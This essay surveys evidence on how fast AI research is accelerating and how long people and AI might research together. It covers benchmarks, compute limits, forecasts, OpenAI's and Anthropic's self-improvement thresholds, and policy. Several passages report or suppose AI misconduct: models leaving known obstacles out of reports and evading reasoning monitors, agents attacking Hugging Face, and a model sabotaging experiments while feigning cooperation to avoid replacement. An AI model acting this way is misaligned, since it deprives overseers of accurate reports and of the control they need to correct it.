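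Public scores leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. If companies always waited one month before releasing a model, the public trend would run a month behind but have the right slope. If the wait grew from one month to four over a year, that year's releases would cover only nine months of progress, and a true pace of 15 points a year would look like about 11.

The choice of tests matters too. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other work that AI does as an agent, while Epoch's depends more on maths at the top end. Those coding skills may be more useful than maths for building the next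 model.

Even on one index, equal steps needn't mean equal gains. Globaia, which republishes the ECI in its own chart, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Epoch's rule of thumb, ten points would raise a one-hour time horizon to four hours, and another ten would raise it to 16. The first step adds three hours and the second adds 12, so steady progress in points would be accelerating progress in hours.

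A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd finds that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their total revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

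### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI is becoming much more useful, discoveries should be coming faster, whether AI works alone or helps people. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a speed-up in public records, using January 2026 as the date when an effect might start to show. They relied on AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain.

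People are finding security flaws faster. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, disclosed six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws published across major organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

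Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean that AI is equally good at finding important ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with ten of the other 21. One security company counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used, though attacks can come months or years after disclosure. People were also paying for much larger searches. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview.

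The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, twice the monthly average for 2025. A paper doesn't necessarily contain a useful discovery, so METR's researchers also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, people working with AI solved two problems from these lists and half of a third, including the famous Jacobian conjecture.

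The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 101 open problems, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. In the eight months after he revised the list in December 2025, they solved two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a whole, that makes three, compared with about 1.2 expected at the old rate. But at that rate, about one in eight such periods would still have three or more solutions, so Green's list alone is weak evidence of acceleration.

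Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in the discovery of faster algorithms, the kind of discovery that would most directly help to build better AI. They looked at seven records of progress, including those for training a small language model, the chess program Stockfish and a theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. AI has contributed to two of the seven records, but its contributions weren't unusually large.

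They call this a puzzle because researchers had reported striking results from AI on problems of this kind. It's also a problem for the simplest explanation, that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, because a computer can time a new algorithm at least as easily as a person can confirm a security flaw. Perhaps people have spent much more money on looking for flaws, or decades of work have left few easy improvements to well-known algorithms.

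Companies may also be keeping their discoveries to themselves. Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software has to report it if they want it fixed, but an AI company gains nothing by giving its rivals a better training method. Anthropic also restricts how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps people develop frontier models. Some of the discoveries that companies do announce are small. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% cut is equivalent to about three days of progress.

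### Progress on real research tasks

The OpenAI records that Naam compares with benchmarks also give a rough idea of change over time. In July 2026, the company's models could finish research tasks about 15 minutes long without help 80% of the time. The average length for the first seven months of the year was much the same. This could mean that progress was flat, though Naam uses the figures to argue that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. For example, the scenario *AI 2027* had forecast a coding horizon of around 11 hours for July, 44 times as long.

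The 80% threshold makes this measure insensitive to some kinds of progress. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded alone only 86% of the time. Some of those failures may have causes unrelated to task length, such as unclear instructions. If one short task in seven fails for such reasons, the success rate starts just above 80% and soon falls below it, however good the model is at long tasks. Yet OpenAI's models doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour tasks between March and October.

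Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, even if those tasks would take a person the same time. So the flat result is weak evidence that AI has stopped getting better at research, and better evidence that people still have to check its work. A ten-step project would succeed only 22% of the time if each step had an 86% chance of success and nobody corrected the mistakes.

### Could a shortage of chips, electricity or data stop progress?

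The computing power used for training has been growing faster than the world's total AI computing capacity. Companies can't keep this up indefinitely, because they need chips, buildings and electricity. Epoch estimates that total capacity has been doubling every seven months, a figure listed among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Unless capacity starts growing faster, training will use a larger and larger share of it, and the growth in training compute will eventually have to slow.

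This would probably make progress slower without stopping it. If the ECI rises 15 points a year when training compute grows 4.5-fold, and computing power supplies 58% of that progress, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, we get:

| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (about the recent rate) | 15 |
| 3.3-fold (in line with total capacity) | 13 |
| 2-fold | 10 |
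| None | 6 |

Even with no growth in training compute, progress would continue at about the rate seen before reasoning models. But the last two rows are probably too optimistic. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a severe shortage of chips or electricity would slow software progress too.

The price of computing power is a possible but ambiguous early warning. Todd says it used to fall by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in about four months in early 2026. Prices could rise because of a shortage, or because AI had become more valuable and companies would pay more to run it. Renting a leading chip cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates one such chip could run ten GPT-5-level AI workers.

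Progress might also slow because companies have already used up a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and it raises reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50% in two years. During those two years, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year. Once reinforcement learning makes up half the total, its compute can't grow much faster than the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, and Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

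The slowdown hadn't appeared in the ECI by the summer of 2026, and given the later score of 173, it probably didn't begin that year. Ord could still be right, since his forecast is about 2027 onwards. His view would look much weaker if the ECI kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year through 2027 while training compute grew no faster than before.

Data is another limit, because people have written only so much useful text. In some fields, however, AI can produce its own practice material and check the answers. Naam's examples are chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He notes that models still need far more training data than people do and have trouble learning reliably from experience. A shortage of data might therefore stop progress in fields where only an expert can judge the answer, while AI keeps improving at mathematics and code.

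### "Lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI helps to improve AI but calls the process "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to be nearly linear. In his view, each improvement helps with the next, but bottlenecks such as human review and the supply of chips reduce the benefit too much for the process to sustain itself.

The straight line on the ECI since 2024 is what Lambert would expect. But we can't tell from it how strong the loop is, because companies were also spending more and more on computing power. Without any help from AI, the line might have flattened despite the same spending.

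Linear progress on this scale could still be very fast. If Epoch's rule of thumb held, three more years at 15 points a year would double the time horizon nine times, from one hour to 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Lambert's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a runaway acceleration, but not to expect a plateau.

### Benchmarks that didn't last

People have often cited hard benchmarks as evidence that AI still lacked some important ability. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. At launch, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version in September, and 99.9% with extra software from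 OpenAI that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

AI models didn't take much longer to solve FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 32% on the corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%.

These results are strong evidence against a plateau in the abilities that the tests measure. They're weaker evidence of acceleration, because a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while AI improves at a constant rate. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's ECI to its expected score on a benchmark. If the steep part of the curve covers 15 ECI points, the best score could rise from 5% to 95% in one year of ordinary progress. It would seem stuck near zero for years before that and near 100% afterwards.

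The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, so a low score may partly reflect the software around the model. That is also a reason to be careful with claims about what a model can't do.

### What would count as evidence either way?

The three possibilities predict different results over the next year or so:

| Measure | Acceleration | Steady growth | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI records | Several above Epoch's range, which tops out at 176 at the start of 2027 | 14 to 15 points a year | Best score falls below the range, whose lower end is 166 at the start of 2027, and stays below it |
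| Time horizons, with longer tasks added | Doubling time falls well below four months | Doubling time stays near four months | Horizons stop growing |
| Public records for algorithms | Several improve faster at about the same time | Most continue at their old rates | Most stall despite heavy use of AI |
| OpenAI's research tasks | The 80% length rises from minutes to hours | Success on long tasks keeps rising gradually | Success stops rising on both short and long tasks |

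Spending on computing power and staff has sped up, so a faster rise in ECI scores is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it would otherwise be. Similarly, slower progress after a cut in spending wouldn't show that researchers were running out of ideas.

These comparisons need scores from a single edition of the index. Epoch revised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about two points, and comparing a new model's score with a trend line from an older edition could make that revision look like seven weeks of extra progress.

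## How long could joint research by people and AI last?

AI research still needs people, and forecasts of when it will stop needing them range from 2027 to several decades away. How long joint research lasts will depend largely on how quickly AI learns the work that people still do, and on whether companies keep people involved once people slow the research down.

### What happened in chess

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won one of these in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer alone. But programs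 kept improving, and over the next decade or so the advantage of adding a person disappeared, so that someone who overrules a top program today usually picks a worse move.

People in these teams contributed mostly by deciding which suggestions to trust. Suppose each difficult position has two reasonable moves. The program picks the better one 60% of the time, and a person who studies both can tell which is better 75% of the time. The team then does better than the program alone. If the program improves to 95% while the person stays at 75%, the person should overrule it only when very sure.

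AI research still seems to be at the stage where a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. If researchers choose well about half the time, Anthropic's test of research judgement implies that Claude Mythos Preview has the better idea 42% of the time and the researcher 58%. Someone who could pick the better idea 70% of the time would beat both. But that advantage would disappear, as it did in chess, if the model got better at choosing.

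Research differs from chess in some ways that favour people. Researchers have to decide what they are looking for, whereas the goal of chess is fixed. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself and learn who won each one. An AI that proposes a new training method may have to wait weeks for the result, so it could take much longer to surpass people's judgement. There may be little left to improve once a chess program plays almost perfectly, but research has no known limit of this kind.

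Other differences between chess and AI research make people's position weaker. Claude now does most of the programming for its successors at Anthropic, which chess programs didn't do for theirs. People still play chess professionally because spectators like to watch people play. An AI company pays researchers for results and has little reason to care whether a person or a machine produced them.

### How long do forecasters expect it to last?

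Most forecasts don't directly estimate how long joint research will last, and they use different events to mark its end. Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate of about three years, for example, covers jobs across the whole economy, so AI could take over AI research well before the three years are up.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, people and AI do useful research together at a fictional company for about a year and a half. AI makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of that year and three times as fast in January 2027. By June 2027, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, and some do harm by micromanaging the AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, though their median estimates were later.

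The writer of the newsletter thezvi says METR's estimate for Anthropic puts the real world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's figures cover only algorithms, while METR's cover all improvement in the models, so the two aren't directly comparable. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as normal. If software normally supplies 42% of progress and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI makes software improve about 2.7 times as fast. The scenario doesn't reach that level until around the end of 2026, so Anthropic was a few months ahead in October. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if progress had been only 1.3 times as fast as normal. In that case, AI makes software improve about 1.6 times as fast, and Anthropic was several months behind.

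Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

The answer depends heavily on how the share of tasks that Claude leads grows. That share reached 26% in August 2026. If it keeps rising at the same rate as between February and August 2026, it will be 51% in February 2027 and reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the February and August figures, it will be at least 92% by February 2027. Even a share of 100% wouldn't mean that people had left the research, because a person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads".

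OpenAI's target falls in the same period. Fortune (2026) reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a year and a half after it announced its "research intern". Unlike the intern, the researcher would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

"Less supervision" could still mean quite a lot of supervision. OpenAI judged that it had built the intern even though people often had to step in during longer tasks. By a similar standard, it could announce an automated researcher in 2028 and still need many human researchers. A company's target is also weak evidence of when something will happen, although OpenAI did meet its previous target by its own measurements.

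Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy much more slowly, over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is stronger for hospitals and banks than for AI companies. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Anthropic's researchers can start using a new model months before anyone outside the company. So even if most of the economy takes decades to adopt AI, AI companies might automate their own research in a few years. Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold research back if the next improvements depend on watching how AI performs in ordinary workplaces.

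| Forecast | Main assumption | When people stop being needed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Automating part of the economy speeds up the rest | About three years after AI can do 20% of jobs |
| *AI 2027* | AI that is excellent at coding soon becomes excellent at research | Around mid-2027 in AI research |
| Todd's extrapolation | Anthropic's index keeps rising roughly as it did in 2026 | Plausibly close to it by the end of 2027 |
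| OpenAI's target | The company succeeds on schedule | Not necessarily by March 2028, since people could still supervise |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ordinary organisations set the pace | Decades away, if it happens |

The weakest point of all the early forecasts is the assumption that AI will acquire the judgement it now lacks almost as quickly as it learned to code. METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own in the most important stages of training. If those stages prove hard to automate, people could remain essential for years while AI does nearly everything else.

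### Should companies build AI to work with researchers?

The discussion so far assumes that companies simply build the most capable AI they can. They could also try to make AI a better research partner. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that this would be safer than trying to automate research and would lead to superintelligence faster.

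Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, want people and AI to improve each other's abilities and understanding as they do research together. They call this "co-improvement". A researcher who approves code she no longer understands is still helping to build the next model, but she isn't improving in their sense.

They argue that joint research would be faster partly because people and AI are good at different things. They also point to past breakthroughs. Image recognition, for instance, advanced when researchers had both ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a new network design. People went through many dead ends to find combinations like this. With AI that is good at helping them, they might find the next one sooner, but AI isn't yet good enough to do this alone.

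Companies already use AI in research, but Weston and Foerster say its skill as a research partner is mostly a by-product of general improvements. They propose measuring that skill directly, with new tests for tasks such as choosing a problem, planning an experiment and working out why something failed, and then training models to do better on the tests. Coding ability improved a lot once companies concentrated on it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same for research collaboration.

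Weston and Foerster's plan is a reasonable way to make AI more helpful, but it might also make people unnecessary sooner. An AI that learns to suggest excellent experiments to a researcher could run them without her. To avoid this, they would have to find skills that help people without helping AI replace them. Explaining results clearly may be one, but most of the skills on their list are also useful to an AI working alone.

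Weston and Foerster's argument that co-improvement is safer doesn't depend on it being faster. If people take part in every step, they have more chances to notice that the research is going in a bad direction. The paper quotes supporters of AI that learns from its own experience, who admit that this approach "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". Weston and Foerster also think AI can help to repair its own faults. For example, a more capable model might detect attempts to trick it into ignoring safety rules.

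But people have to understand the research well enough to use those chances. A team might meet every morning to approve plans that only the AI could properly evaluate. The paper offers arguments and a research programme, but no experiment comparing joint teams with autonomous AI on speed or safety.

Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, much as the autonomous approach would. On this view, joint research is a safer route to the same outcome. Yet they also envision a world in which humans are "always a necessary" part of research and decisions. If AI surpasses people at every task, as they expect in the long run, people will remain necessary only if society decides that they should be.

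### Would competition remove people anyway?

A company might not be able to keep human review as AI gets faster. Suppose a research project needs eight days of work by AI and two days of human review. Skipping the review shortens the project from ten days to eight. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 2.8, most of it review. Skipping the review would then let the company finish the project 3.5 times as fast.

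Review can still save time overall if it catches enough mistakes. If one project in ten contains a mistake that would take 30 days to undo, a reviewer who always finds it saves an average of three days per project, which is more than the two days the review takes. If only one project in a hundred contains such a mistake, the reviewer saves an average of only 0.3 days, and a company that cares only about speed will stop reviewing.

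That calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. The rare mistake might be a flaw that makes the next model dangerous, mostly to them. So the company could have a good commercial reason to remove people well before it was safe. Companies already leave some checking to AI when there is too much for people to read, as Anthropic does with its agents' actions.

But competition may not always remove people. Passenger planes can fly themselves for most of a journey, but they still carry pilots because regulators require them and passengers expect them. A rule like that works best when it applies to every airline, and the same would be true of a rule requiring human review at AI companies.

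Weston and Foerster favour another response, which is to do more research openly so that others can check and build on it. They accept that some results may be too dangerous to publish, but warn against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real reason is commercial. Openness could also speed up everyone's research, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting much of METR's report. In a takeoff lasting only a few years, it would be worth quickly publishing methods that make AI research safer, but perhaps not methods that make it faster.

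### Could AI refuse to build its successor?

The joint stage could last longer if AI systems avoided improving themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reasons not to. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.

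Salib starts from the usual reasons to worry about powerful AI. A capable system can have almost any goal, and most goals give it a reason to survive and acquire resources. It's also hard to give a system exactly the goals you intended. He points out that an AI would face the same difficulty if it built a more capable AI.

Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, which then starts dismantling the first AI's computers. Giving the second AI the same goal may not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the stronger one has a reason to eliminate the other. He thinks most of the difficulty would remain even if an AI changed its own code instead of building a new one.

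What happens next depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that the improved AI could be dangerous to it, and making sure the improved AI shares its goals. An AI that gets the first ability before the other two might go ahead without seeing the danger. An AI that has the first two but not the third should wait. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, because people already understand the danger but can't yet make sure an AI shares their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

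AI systems might still improve themselves because they expect others to do so, just as companies continue to race despite the risks. Salib replies that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do, and he cites recent work in algorithmic game theory.

Current models fit Salib's prediction poorly. They can explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, but they still write most of Anthropic's code. This may only mean that they don't have lasting goals of their own that a successor would threaten. His argument could still apply to later systems that have such goals.

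Even then, research might slow down rather than pause. A company could retrain or replace a model that openly refused to help, so a model with a strong reason to avoid replacement might do better by appearing to cooperate while it sabotaged the experiments. The sabotage would be a serious problem, and people might not know about it.

An AI that wanted to improve itself would need to make its successor share its own goals, which might not be human ones. Once it knew how to do that, it would have no reason to wait for people to work out how to give AI human goals. So Salib gives a real reason to question the assumption that any capable AI would improve itself, but it would be unwise to rely on the plateau he predicts.

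### The line Anthropic drew

Companies have tied some of their safety commitments to how much AI speeds up research. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it hadn't reached this point, but METR thought that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, then wrote in a statement quoted by thezvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

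Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count the whole company's acceleration or only the part AI caused. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the whole company is almost at the threshold. But if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which is somewhat below the threshold. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than this difference, so a cautious company would act as if it had crossed the threshold.

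As Rodriguez describes it, crossing the line doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down. Better security would make it harder for a rival or a hostile government to steal a model and start its own joint research from the same point. Monitoring could catch an AI tampering with experiments. Both would be useful throughout a takeoff lasting years if they were in place near the beginning.

The dispute shows how slowly this can work. METR published its review almost four months after 15 July. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in that time. ETV Bharat quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as promising that the company will report on where it stands against its policy and announce new security and safety measures. A company could tolerate a few delays like this in a three-year takeoff, but taking the measures first and arguing about the exact number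 afterwards would be much safer.

### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

The lower threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High", is the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it has a superhuman research scientist agent, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

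| Line | What crosses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | AI fits two years of progress into one | Have stronger security and monitor its AI development |
| OpenAI's "High" | Every researcher in effect gains a skilled assistant | Meet its "High" standard of security |
| OpenAI's "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or new generations five times as fast for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

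OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol didn't reach that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI called Astra the first model it had released outside the company to reach "High", so an unreleased model could have reached it earlier.

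*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the system card, describes the five tests behind the rating. Astra had to find out why research experiments had failed, write faster code for a chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model, and compete on machine learning problems. People supplied each task and a way to score it. So the rating is good evidence that Astra can do much of a research engineer's work, but little evidence about whether it could decide what to research.

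"High" therefore describes joint research, not its end. The main requirement at "High" is security, and OpenAI doesn't have to make Astra do less research. The company may also be relying on Astra's own account of that research. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, the new Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

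OpenAI's list of dangers includes a model altering test results, producing bad training data or adding weaknesses to research software, all of which a misleading report could hide. These changes could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but make later models less safe. Joint research gives people little control if the information they rely on is false, even if their decisions are sensible given that information.

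The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the "Critical" line is too permissive because OpenAI allows a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic chose twofold. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself and doesn't define "generational improvement" or specify how many months "several" means. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluation.

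The delay is probably the most serious problem. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that a fivefold acceleration would last, its models would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop, or 30 months if it waited six. The other test, having a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner and prevent this, but only if people agreed that it had been met.

The post suggests halting when an AI's time horizon, as METR measures it at a 50% success rate, passes two months. That threshold would be clearer, and an independent body could check it. But two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, and METR already considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. If time horizons double every four months, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would reach two months in about a year and a half, so METR or someone else would need to develop much longer tests before then.

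OpenAI has added other checks since its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains its most capable models without live internet access and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

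These reviews give people a definite point at which they can say no. They could work well for several years if a new generation takes months to develop. If each generation takes six months, reviews that add two months make it take a third longer. If AI reduces the six months to one, the same reviews make each generation take three times as long, and the company will be under much more pressure to shorten them.

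### Calls to slow down

A company that doesn't want to weaken its reviews can try to persuade everyone to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed.

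Slowing down could extend the joint stage considerably. If the stage had 18 months left at Anthropic's October pace, it would last almost three years at the company's old pace. But slowing down alone would be risky. If a developer with a six-month lead halved its speed and its nearest rival didn't slow down, the rival would catch up in a year.

Companies would also need to know whether the others were keeping their word. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't rule out an acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If a company reduced its acceleration from 1.9 to 1.3, outsiders with the same evidence might not be able to tell. An agreement about something countable, such as the computing power used for training, would be easier to check, though companies could then concentrate on better software.

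Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, separately from METR's assessment, and they could notice a change sooner than someone who visits once a year. But the company also has strong reasons not to slow down. METR found that it was accelerating while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown, and in early November it was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. These facts make a voluntary promise less reassuring, though they don't prove that Amodei was insincere, since a company may want everyone to slow down but not want to go first.

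EconoTimes reports that Californian nonprofits have asked a court to stop five groups of AI developers from developing or deploying more capable systems. The nonprofits also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

A ban on only autonomous research would make the joint stage permanent by law wherever it applied. Courts would have to decide where assistance ends. The hardest cases would be projects that Claude "leads" under a person's supervision. If such projects were legal, a company might comply by having someone approve each one without reading it. If they were banned, the law would affect more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

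### Policies for an uncertain pace

Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for policies that would perform well whether AI research accelerated quickly, gradually or hardly at all. This way they didn't have to choose a forecast first, which is sensible when some forecasters expect the joint stage to end in 2027 and others expect it to last decades.

They emphasise a danger that already exists and would remain at any of these speeds. AI agents that do research inside a company have the same access as a trusted employee to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence the models it was helping to build without stealing anything, and the company might not notice for several generations of models.

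Companies can reduce this risk without knowing how long people will stay involved. They can give each agent access only to the files it needs, keep records that agents can't change, and have people recheck a random sample of experiments from the beginning. If takeoff takes three years, a company has to do this while its researchers can still understand the experiments. If it takes thirty, the company can improve its methods many times but will also have to keep paying for checks that rarely find anything.

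Governments also need better information from companies before they can set rules for this stage. Long before a legislature agreed on a limit, it could require regular reports on how much research AI does. If takeoff lasted a few years, annual reports might arrive only two or three times, so quarterly reports would be much more useful. It would also help if companies reported immediately whenever they removed people from a decision.
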